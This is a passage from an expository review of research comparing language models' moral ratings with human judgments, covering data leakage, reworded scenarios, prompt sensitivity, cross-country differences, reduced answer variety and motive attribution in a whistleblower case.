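- a test for the ratings themselves, such as counting exact matches, comparing the probability of the published mean with that of its neighbours, or asking with and without the name of the source
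- the correlation and the average error for older and newer scenarios separately, within the same range of human means, and again without every scenario that any of the tests flagged

Researchers can avoid much of this work by writing new scenarios and keeping them offline until they have tested the model, which would also show whether the match generalises. If the scenarios are already published and the tests find no leakage, researchers can report only that result and an estimate of how large a leak the tests would have missed. For example, if a completion test catches only one in ten of the scenarios that a model has read, it would find none among five 59% of the time even if the model had read all five.

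## Does the match survive rewording and new scenarios?

When a new word turns a misdeed into something harmless, a model that has learned how people judge acts should change its rating, but one that relies on how similar sentences usually sound may not. Schröder and colleagues tested this by rewriting 30 of the 464 scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words, sometimes altering only one letter. For example, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him".

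They recruited 400 people in the United States, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each participant rated either the original sentences or the reworded ones. The instructions warned that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors.

Four models rated each sentence ten times under the same instructions: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur. Centaur is a version of that Llama model that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

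| | r with people, originals | r with people, reworded | r between own two sets of ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

All four models matched people almost perfectly on the original sentences and much less well on the reworded ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with the rewording. Thirty scenarios are too few to rank the models on the reworded sentences. The 95% interval around 0.46 runs from 0.12 to 0.70, and the one around 0.64 runs from 0.36 to 0.81. Still, the table shows no sign that Centaur's extra training on psychology experiments helped.

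People's ratings of the original sentences correlate at 0.54 with their ratings of the reworded ones. A program that stored the original averages and ignored the rewording would therefore score 0.54, about the same as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original sentences correlate at 0.52 with people's ratings of the reworded ones, so seeing the new wording barely improved its predictions. Llama improved slightly more, from 0.55 using its ratings of the original sentences to 0.64 using its ratings of the reworded ones.

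The individual sentences show where people and GPT-4o-mini parted ways.

| Original | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed the lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in | neighbour → mosquito | -2.36 → 1.22 | -3.47 → -3.28 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | wrongfully → rightfully | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Took a shortcut on the marathon course in order to win | took a shortcut → ran | -2.51 → 1.22 | -3.80 → -3.90 |
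| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner | owner → key | 3.36 → -0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | stray cats → rats | -2.78 → 1.24 | -3.96 → -1.59 |
| Copied a classmate's answer sheet on an exam | answer sheet → notes | -2.24 → -1.27 | -3.80 → -2.37 |
| Drove an hour out of their way to pick up a friend | hour → second | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

### Does the narrower range explain the fall?

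The reworded sentences cover less of the scale, which by itself lowers a correlation. The standard deviation of the mean human ratings is 2.9 for the original sentences and 1.3 for the reworded ones. The formula for range restriction predicts that this alone would lower the correlation from 0.99 to about 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.97 to about 0.87 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The actual correlations are 0.53 and 0.46. The prediction is rough, because most of the reworded sentences lie in the middle of the scale, where there were no original sentences, but the drop is too large for the narrower range to explain fully.

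Noise in the human means doesn't explain it either. If about half of the 374 participants rated the reworded sentences, the noise ceiling for that set is about 0.99.

Measures that don't depend on the range of ratings show the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error rose from 0.89 points on the original sentences to 2.78 on the reworded ones. A program that always answered 0 would have been off by an average of only 1.11 points.

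The clearest evidence is that people's average rating changed sign on eight of the 30 items, while GPT-4o-mini's changed sign on none. Some of these reversals are less convincing because people's new average was close to zero. Laying off a squad of surrendering enemy troops (the original had "executed") got 0.04, which is effectively neutral, and paying off debts before buying food for one's children got -0.32. But the averages for the mosquito, the rats, the marathon and the prisoners all ended up more than a point on the other side of zero. The spread of the ratings can't explain why a model gives a strongly positive rating to a campaign that people on average condemn.

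The case is weaker for Llama and Centaur. Their ratings of the original and reworded versions correlate at 0.80 and 0.83, and Schröder and colleagues did not find a significant difference between these figures and people's 0.54 after correcting for multiple tests. They then fitted lines that predict the reworded ratings from the original ones. For both models, separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better than a shared line, so these models do react to the rewording, but not in the way people do.

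These results all come from sentences that the researchers wrote to separate wording from meaning, so a correlation of about 0.5 on them does not estimate how well a model would do on an ordinary new scenario.

### Misreading or failing to generalise?

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise by similarity of wording rather than of meaning. The models may instead have misread some very strange sentences. Besides the elderly mosquito, the set includes a man who blocks his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, a neighbour who wants his dog painted, and a tree that someone rescues from an injured kitten. A model trained mostly on sensible text might treat such words as mistakes, despite the warning.

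Oddness can't be the whole explanation, because six of the eight reversals involve ordinary things, such as rat traps, rightfully convicted prisoners and the key to a briefcase. GPT-4o-mini gave -3.9 to running on a marathon course in order to win, which is normal behavior in a marathon, and its ten answers hardly varied.

Similarity of text doesn't fully explain the pattern either. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by 2.37 points when the stray cats became rats, and it changed more than people's ratings did when the classmate's answer sheet became notes. Some small changes in wording therefore affected the model's rating, while others of the same size didn't. An explanation based on overlapping words would have to account for this difference, and the study doesn't offer a way to predict which changes will matter.

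People may have misread some sentences too. They gave an average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, with a standard deviation of 2.67, and many of them probably read "into" as "across". The average standard deviation for all 30 items rose from 1.6 for the originals to 2.2 for the reworded versions. The item about rightfully convicted prisoners had the highest, at 2.93. People may have disagreed about prison, or some may have noticed the changed word while others missed it. If some missed it, the ratings of careful readers alone would be even further from the model's.

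A few extra questions would separate the two explanations:

- In a separate conversation, ask the model who was trying to get into the lift. If it answers "a neighbour", it has misread the sentence. If it answers "a mosquito" but still rates the act at -3.28, it has picked up the word without using it in its judgment.
- Describe the same act in unfamiliar words, such as shutting an insect out of a lift. If the rating becomes neutral, the resemblance to the old sentence was the problem.
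- Add equally strange words that have no moral importance, for example by giving the elderly neighbour a hat made of cheese. If the ratings become erratic there too, the model has trouble with odd sentences in general.

Schröder and colleagues ran none of these checks. Whether a model misreads sentences or fails to generalise matters to anyone who wants to use its ratings. Researchers can avoid misreading by writing plain sentences and asking comprehension questions, but a failure to generalise would affect even plain sentences whenever a new study departs from the familiar version of an act.

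The required answer format can also make a model look less able than it is. RIET Lab tested how well twelve frontier models (the most capable available) apply a moral principle to a case. Follow-up experiments suggested that a large share of the low scores came from the output format and the framing of the task rather than from an inability to reason. Asking for only a number may similarly understate a model's ability, although nobody has shown this for the reworded sentences.

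### Would other models do better?

The four models were already small or old when the study appeared in 2025, and unlike many newer models, none of them reasons at length before answering. Schröder and colleagues also say that Dillion and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the 2023 study used text-davinci-003. The result therefore doesn't directly show how the original model would have rated the mosquito scenario.

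The study appears to have no published reply, and no one appears to have rerun it on the models of 2026. It would be surprising if the best of them still rated a campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners as a good deed. A rerun would be easy because Schröder and colleagues have posted the ratings and printed all 60 sentences, but these may have leaked into training data, so a convincing rerun would need new pairs.

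### Rewording that leaves the meaning alone

The opposite test changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the rating should stay the same. This works only if the moral case is unchanged. Otherwise, as *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a shift in the rating could be a proper response to a different case. That study added distracting details to moral vignettes and had two experts check a sample. After 30 vignettes, the experts agreed almost completely that the additions were morally irrelevant.

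The most direct evidence on graded ratings comes from *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max. It compares the original wording of a random fifth of its dilemmas with two paraphrases. Depending on the model, the most common rating was identical across all three wordings in 50% to 75% of these dilemmas. The ranking of dilemmas by rating was much more stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.87 between wordings in every model.

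A rank correlation of 0.87 between a model's ratings under two wordings could still weaken the match with people's ratings. Suppose that the model's ratings under the first wording have a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's. If the paraphrase changes the model's ratings in ways unrelated to people's, the correlation with people's ratings under the second wording would be about 0.95 × 0.87, or 0.83. The loss would probably be smaller on a set as varied as the 464 scenarios, where ratings of kindness and cruelty are too far apart for a paraphrase to reverse their order.

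Results for longer stories are similarly mixed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts came from the first three months of 2025, to reduce overlap with training data. A separate model edited the posts, and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault.

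Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than chance variation, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. The retellings kept the events but removed the forum's jargon, and some replaced "I" with "the main person".

Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and found that all of them preserved the conflict. But people, like the models, might judge a narrator differently from a stranger in a third-person account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured whether the models agreed with their own earlier verdicts, so the 24.3% shows that the models' verdicts were unstable, but not how much people's verdicts would also change.

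### Labels, order and layout

A researcher can also change only the prompt around the scenario. Oh and Demberg (2025) did this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose who dies. They used 50,000 pairs of outcomes and counted how often a model changed its answer when a detail of the prompt changed.

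| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1/Case 2" became "(A)/(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two outcomes swapped places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Double bars separated the sections | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| The instruction became a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| Same answer under all 16 prompts | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

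The Mistral model changed its answer in 78% of cases when the outcomes swapped places, because it mostly chose by label. The largest model was the most stable, but it gave the same answer under all 16 prompts for only about one pair in eight.

A model that chooses options by their labels can appear to have a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier study's program had distributed outcomes unevenly between the labels. In about three-quarters of the pairs that set people against pets, "Case 1" favoured the pets, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to value pets above people.

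They also ran a control to check whether the models misread the scenarios. One option killed the pedestrians and the other spared them, so there was a correct answer. The models were highly accurate on these pairs across the different prompts, so they could follow the instructions and understand the descriptions. Their answers became unstable when considerations conflicted. A similar control would have strengthened the study of reworded sentences.

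Most of the 464 scenarios resemble the control more than the dilemmas, since one reading is obvious. They also present one act at a time, so the labels and order of options can't affect the answer. The instability that Oh and Demberg found is therefore a poor guide to how much the 0.95 would change under a different prompt. A forced choice also exaggerates small differences, because a slight change in the model's leaning can turn a narrow yes into a no but might move a graded rating by only a tenth of a point.

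The instructions can still affect the verdict substantially when a case is contested. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and whether the instructions were in the user's message or in a separate system message. The verdicts agreed in only 67.6% of cases. Agreement would probably be higher on the forum's usual mixture of posts, because the sample for this test contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including "no one at fault", which is the least stable.

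### A newly written crash

In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a bias found in earlier work, in which people blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same accident. In their first two experiments, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 published scenarios. The models might have seen those scenarios in training, so the researchers wrote a new one for the third experiment, in which a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. They collected answers from 259 Chinese participants and from the models at the same time, in November 2023.

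Participants read about either a human driver or a fully automated vehicle, then rated blame from 1 to 10. For the automated vehicle, they rated the driving system and its manufacturer together.

| | Blame, machine | Blame, human driver | Difference in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

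Both models' answers put more blame on the machine, as people's did. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers. GPT-4's effect is five times as large as people's by this measure, but only twice as large in scale points. The rest of the exaggeration arises because GPT-4's answers vary less, with a standard deviation of about 1, compared with 2.5 for people. Cohen's d is also misleading for GPT-3.5, whose difference in points is smaller than people's even though its d is more than twice theirs.

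The models matched people's judgments of the new crash no worse than those of the published ones. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 showed no bias in blame. In the second, people in the original study judged the driverless car's actions more intentional and the car more responsible, while the models mostly showed the opposite pattern. Chu and colleagues suggest that the models assigned some of the responsibility to the car's developers, whom that question left out. If the models had simply been repeating published results, one would expect them to do better on the published scenarios.

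This is good but narrow evidence that the models' agreement with people extends beyond text they could have seen. The new crash was modelled on the earlier ones, and a model guessing at random would get the direction of a single difference right half the time. Agreement on feelings was worse. GPT-4 reported a stronger negative feeling about the machine's crash, whereas people reported no difference.

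Several hundred new scenarios covering the whole scale would be a much stronger test of the 2023 result, but they could still be too easy. *Discerning What Matters* criticises the field's reliance on ready-made scenarios with their morally relevant features already highlighted, and new scenarios written in the same style would have the same weakness.

### Does the model shift when people do?

Psychologists often care more about how a rating changes with the circumstances than about the rating of a single act. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tests such changes. It takes dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages, and adds one of three kinds of context. One version states the good consequences, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and the third makes the hostages "your family".

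Nearly all of the 22 models, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people who answered 20 of the dilemmas shifted in the same direction. Personal relationships had the largest effect on them, at 12.2 points, followed by emotional descriptions at 10.5 and consequences at 8.3, whereas consequences had the largest effect on most models.

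The next table compares agreement on the basic dilemmas with agreement on the shifts. The first column of figures gives the share of dilemmas on which the model and people gave the same kind of answer (break the rule, keep it, or roughly even). The other columns give rank correlations between the model's shifts and people's across the dilemmas.

| Model | Same basic answer | Shifts: consequences | Shifts: emotion | Shifts: relationship |
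|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small open-weight model, agreed with people on only seven of the 20 basic dilemmas, but for two of the three kinds of added context, its answers shifted more like people's than the other models' did. The paper concludes that agreement on the basic cases doesn't imply human-like shifts. GPT-4o-mini's answers partly followed people's when the added context made ordinary sense, which should be weighed against the mosquito example.

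The correlations are less informative than they look because the shifts in people's answers are very noisy. Each person saw one of four versions of a dilemma, so about 33 people answered each version. The difference between two percentages from groups of that size has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a perfect predictor of the true shifts would therefore probably show a correlation well below 1. Reducing the standard error to 4 points would take nine times as many people, or almost 1,200 across the four versions.

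## Whose average does the model match?

The human averages in these comparisons come mostly from Americans. Mickelberg and colleagues used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit) for their 160 statements. It consisted of 205 women, 189 men and six others, aged 18 to 73. Trott, Strimling and colleagues, and Schröder and colleagues also collected ratings in the United States. The Chinese participants who judged the supermarket vehicle's crash are an exception.

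Some of the 464 scenarios assume an American setting too. One describes refusing to stand for the pledge of allegiance, which people rated -1.13 on average and GPT-3.5 rated 0.45. Others would get different ratings in other countries. People gave a scenario in which two first cousins marry in an elaborate wedding an average of -2.7, and GPT-3.5 gave it 0. That is one of the model's larger errors, but in Pakistan, where cousin marriage is common, the average would probably be much closer to 0.

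### Why a match with men and women separately shows little

GPT-3.5's ratings correlate above 0.93 with those of each gender and age group, which would be impressive if the groups disagreed with each other. The invented ratings below show what happens if the groups mostly agree.

| Act | Group A | Group B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicked a dog | -3.4 | -3.2 | -4.0 |
| Took money from a found wallet | -2.5 | -2.2 | -3.0 |
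| Solved a crossword | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Helped move a piano | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Saved a man's life | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Burned the country's flag | -2.6 | 0.2 | -2.5 |

On the first five acts, the groups' averages are within 0.3 points of each other, and the model's ratings correlate with them at 0.998 and 0.996. A model that matched group A this well would also match group B, even if it had no information about group B.

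Flag burning is the only act the groups really disagree about. Adding it lowers the model's correlation with group B to 0.94, which is still above 0.93, even though the model rates flag burning 2.7 points below that group's average.

If a model correlates with one group at a, and the two groups' averages correlate with each other at b, its correlation with the second group can't be lower than

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

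With a = 0.95 and b = 0.99, the minimum is about 0.90, and the most likely value is about 0.94. Dillion and colleagues don't report b for their groups, so we can't tell how much their check adds.

They do warn that, according to earlier research, most language models fail to capture the views of Americans over 65 and the highly religious. The Mickelberg sample could hardly be used to test this for age, because its participants were 34 on average (standard deviation 12), so very few can have been over 65.

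A better test would be to ask the model to estimate each group's average separately, then compare the estimated differences with the real ones. This would need a larger sample, because with about 50 women and 50 men per statement and a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.3 points, which would hide most small disagreements.

### Estimating the moral values of 48 countries

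Moral views differ more between countries than between men and women in one online sample, so comparing countries is a harder test. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries.

The survey measures six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Participants rated statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers weighted the answers to reflect each country's age and sex distribution. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer the same questions. They repeated every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers, or 2,160 per country (Dolan 2026, *Scientists tested AI's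 moral compass*).

To measure the overall error for a country, they used the Euclidean distance between the six estimates and the six human averages:

distance = √[Σ(estimate − human average)²]

If a model were half a point off on all six concerns, the distance would be 1.22. The distance is the same whether the estimates are too high or too low, so the researchers also compared the levels of the estimates with those of the real answers.

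The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their ratings were furthest from people's in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Among individual values, the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries.

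The language of the questions doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated non-Western values. A different questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, gave similar results. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) likewise found that prompting models in many languages did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

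Part of the error could come from how people use rating scales. In some countries, people are more likely to agree with any survey statement, which raises their scores on all six concerns. If a model's predictions did not reflect this habit, the model would seem to underestimate their morality. That would still be an error for a researcher who wants to predict ratings, but "stereotyping" would describe it less well. The participants also answered online, so they may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. If that makes their answers more Western, the models' errors about the whole population could be larger than the study found.

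People also misjudge the moral views of other groups. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, participants answered a moral questionnaire as they thought a typical conservative would. On average they gave concerns about harm a relevance score of 2.46, while the conservatives in the sample gave 3.43. A model can therefore misjudge a foreign country's average and still come closer than a typical person would, but a survey of that country would be more accurate than either.

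### How a high international correlation is possible

Other studies found much closer matches, though not for every model. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared models with two international surveys and found that earlier or smaller models often had correlations near zero or below. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models on the same surveys. The best correlated at about 0.90 with World Values Survey answers on 19 topics from 55 countries.

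A correlation like this can be high even if a model predicts the differences between countries poorly. People nearly everywhere condemn bribery more than divorce, so some of the variation in the answers is between topics. If a program gave every country the worldwide average answer on each topic, its correlation with the real answers would be the square root of the share of variance that lies between topics. If that share were 70%, the correlation would be 0.84.

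To test whether a model captures differences between countries, researchers can subtract each topic's worldwide average from both the model's and people's answers, then correlate what is left. They should also report the errors in scale points, as the study of 48 countries did.

### What the average hides

Even within one country, two acts can have the same average rating for very different reasons. Americans rated the two acts below on the scale from -4 to 4, the first for Mickelberg and colleagues and the second for Schröder and colleagues.

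| Act | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a coworker's funeral because of an old disagreement | -1.40 | 1.34 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | -1.35 | 2.93 |

Most people thought skipping the funeral was somewhat bad. The campaign divided them much more. Two camps, with 70% of people at -3.3 and 30% at 3.1, would produce a mean of -1.38 and a standard deviation of 2.93, almost the same as in the table, yet nobody's rating would be close to -1.35. Some of the second camp may also have misread "rightfully" as "wrongfully". A comparison of means can't reveal either the split or the misreading.

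Smaller differences of this kind are common within a single sample. In the Mickelberg data, taking $50 from a found wallet and refusing to replace a friend's broken vase have nearly the same mean rating (-2.35 and -2.34), but their standard deviations are 1.88 and 1.29.

### Comparing shares instead of means

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' verdicts divide the way people's do. They used posts from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts without the forum's jargon and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 verdicts each. They asked each model for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given.

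Their measure is the difference between the two shares of "acceptable" verdicts:

gap = |share of people who say "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that say "acceptable"|

If 60% of commenters find an act acceptable and the model says so in 95% of its answers, the gap is 0.35.

The researchers also measured consensus, the share of people who gave the majority verdict. It runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The dilemmas were spread almost evenly over this range, so it is easy to calculate how well two simple programs would do, one that always gives the majority verdict and one that says "acceptable" exactly half the time.

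| | Average gap, all dilemmas | Average gap, most divided dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | 0.23 to 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Mixture of all the models | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Always the majority verdict | about 0.25 | about 0.45 |
| Always half and half | about 0.25 | about 0.05 |

The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed, and less well as agreement fell. On average, the OpenAI models did about as well as a coin toss. But they behaved more like the first program, often settling on one verdict, usually "acceptable", even when people were evenly divided.

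The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because commenters judged the original posts and the models judged rewritten ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling such posts from another point of view changed about a quarter of models' verdicts. Reddit commenters are also an unusual sample. They can read each other's verdicts before giving their own, so a survey might have found more disagreement.

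### GPT-3.5 and the "correct answer" effect

Answers varied even less with text-davinci-003, the model behind the correlation of 0.95. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 studies on it about 1,000 times each. The studies came from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people.

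Six of the 14 studies couldn't be analysed as planned because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question. The paper calls this the "correct answer" effect, since the model seemed to treat matters of opinion as if they had a right answer.

In one of the six studies, the question is whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. The model answered no in all 1,030 runs, compared with 83% of 6,842 people. In another, a board chairman's decision has a harmful side effect. The model chose the highest of seven degrees of blame in every run, but only 49% of people did. In both cases the model always gave the most common human answer, so its answers showed none of the disagreement found among people.

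Some of the uniform answers reflected the order of the options, not opinion. When Park and colleagues asked about political orientation, 99.6% of runs chose the last option, "strongly conservative". When they reversed the order, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal", which was now last.

Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, measured the loss of variety on graded scales. They gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on the same six moral concerns 1,000 times. The answers of people from 19 populations had 43 to 121 times the variance of the model's answers, or roughly 7 to 11 times the standard deviation. Pooling the populations widens the human spread, but probably not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

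They argue that running a model repeatedly is like asking one participant the same question again and again. The variation in the answers reflects the model's uncertainty, and there is no reason this should match how much people differ from one another.

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, even on questions where people agree. If a model says "impermissible" 99% of the time at a temperature of 1, the odds of 99 to 1 become 99^(1/T) to 1 at a temperature of T. A temperature of about 2.9 would give 17% dissent, matching the people who judged the trolley case. But it would also give 17% dissent on any other question where the model was equally sure, including whether it is wrong to torture cats.

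### Do personas or newer models restore the disagreement?

Describing a different person in each prompt has had little success in making models' answers vary. Park and colleagues repeated the trolley question with random descriptions, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. The model still answered in all 982 runs that pushing the man was impermissible.

Russo and colleagues tried two kinds of persona with later models. The first gave an age and a gender. For the second, they added a political leaning and inferred all three traits from the forums where commenters had posted. The average gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, slightly larger than those of the OpenAI models without personas.

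Simple personas can't restore much disagreement if most of it lies within demographic groups. The total variance of people's ratings is the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' means. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of men and women, their average ratings differ by 0.3 points, and ratings across the whole sample have a standard deviation of 1.5. Each group's mean is then 0.15 points from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 0.15², or 0.0225, which is 1% of the total of 2.25. A model that gave every simulated man the men's average and every simulated woman the women's average would lose the other 99% of the variance.

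The problem persists in newer models. Russo and colleagues included o1 and o3-mini, which reason before answering, in their tests. In the 2026 paper on context sensitivity, models in the Claude 4.5 and GPT series were much less likely than people to be evenly divided on a dilemma.

Giving the simulated people different values seems more promising. For each run, Russo and colleagues drew a short list of values, such as honesty or autonomy, according to how often commenters had mentioned them when discussing the dilemma's topic. The model had to judge the dilemma by those values. The average gap was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the mixture of models. In the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5.

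The last figure looks too good, because with 32 answers per dilemma, some error is expected by chance. If people were evenly divided, even a model whose probability of saying "acceptable" exactly equalled the human share would miss that share by about 7 points on average. The method also took its values from comments in the same dataset, so the result doesn't show that the method works on topics where nobody has collected people's reasons.

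### When the spread doesn't matter

It doesn't matter that the model's answers vary little if the user needs only the mean and the model predicts the mean of the right population. More variation would only make the estimate less precise. For example, a researcher who wants 20 misdeeds that Americans consider about equally bad can ignore how much the model's answers vary.

The reply fails when the researcher has to plan a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, a study needs roughly 16s²/d² people in each group, where s is the standard deviation of individual ratings. With s = 1.5 and d = 0.5, that is 144 people per group. GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same item typically had a standard deviation of 0.26 or less. A researcher who used 0.26 as s would recruit about four people per group and very likely miss the difference.

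It also fails if the population changes. Suppose another country has the same two camps on the prisoners' campaign, but with their sizes reversed, so that 30% of people rate it -3.3 and 70% rate it 3.1. The average rises from about -1.4 to about 1.2. Someone who knows each camp's rating and new size can calculate the new average, but the old average alone is not enough.

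## Does a matching verdict mean matching judgments behind it?

Two people can both rate an act at -3 and disagree about what made it wrong. One may object that the person meant harm, the other that somebody got hurt. Their ratings will keep matching as long as the harmful acts they read about are also the ones meant to cause harm.

Suppose that people weigh intention and damage equally, while a model considers only damage. If the two features vary equally across the scenarios and correlate with each other at ρ, the model's ratings correlate with people's at

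r = √[(1 + ρ) / 2]

If intention and damage have a correlation (ρ) of 0.8 across the scenarios, a model that considers only one of them could still reach the 2023 correlation with people's ratings (r = 0.95), despite ignoring half of what people care about. If intention and damage were unrelated, the same model would reach only 0.71.

Psychologists who test theories write scenarios that separate such features. For example, they might compare a failed poisoning, which was intended but did no damage, with an accidental one that did. They also often need to know more than the verdict. A theory might be that people think badly of a whistleblower when they suspect a wish to hurt a colleague. To test it, researchers have to know which motive each participant inferred and how that relates to the participant's verdict. A model that reached the right verdict in some other way would give them misleading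 data.

### A whistleblower's motives

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, which Xiaoyan Wu and Jean-Claude Dreher posted in September 2026, compares attributed motives as well as verdicts. In its scenario, Dr Schmitt, a physician at a German hospital, bills a health insurer for services that patients did not receive. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and, depending on the version, either says nothing or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

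The human answers came from two samples that other researchers had already published. In one, 125 people read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team. In the other, 742 people read a scenario in which they heard about it some time afterwards. Each person saw one version and rated Dr Bauer from 1 to 6 on 16 character traits, such as honest and loyal, and on 12 statements about motives. The statements covered duty, a wish to help, self-interest and hostility, with three on each.

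Wu and Dreher gave the same questions to five models. Each model answered each version 200 times, playing people of different ages and genders, some of them students.

The models' average character ratings correlated with those of the smaller sample at 0.90 to 0.95, and with those of the larger one at 0.75 to 0.94. Each correlation is based on only four averages, which is too few to show much. Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.92 even though it rated Dr Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08), while people rated it 0.68 points higher for going to the newspaper.

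Differences in scale points are more informative. The table shows how the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud in any of the three ways instead of staying silent. The human figures are from the sample of 125.

| Rating | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | -0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +2.60 | +3.52 |
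| Hostility | +0.66 | +0.26 | -0.20 | +0.49 | -0.15 | -0.38 |
| Self-interest | -0.80 | -0.31 | -1.06 | -2.76 | -0.73 | -3.07 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +3.62 | +3.93 |
| Character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +2.27 | +2.61 |

People and models both gave higher ratings for character and sense of duty to a physician who reported fraud than to one who kept quiet. But people thought the physician who reported it was no more motivated to help others, while every model's rating of helpful motives was higher for that physician, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also gave higher hostility ratings than the models did, mainly when the physician, Dr Bauer, went to the newspaper. In that case, people's average hostility rating was 3.68, while the models' averages ranged from 1.32 to 2.63.

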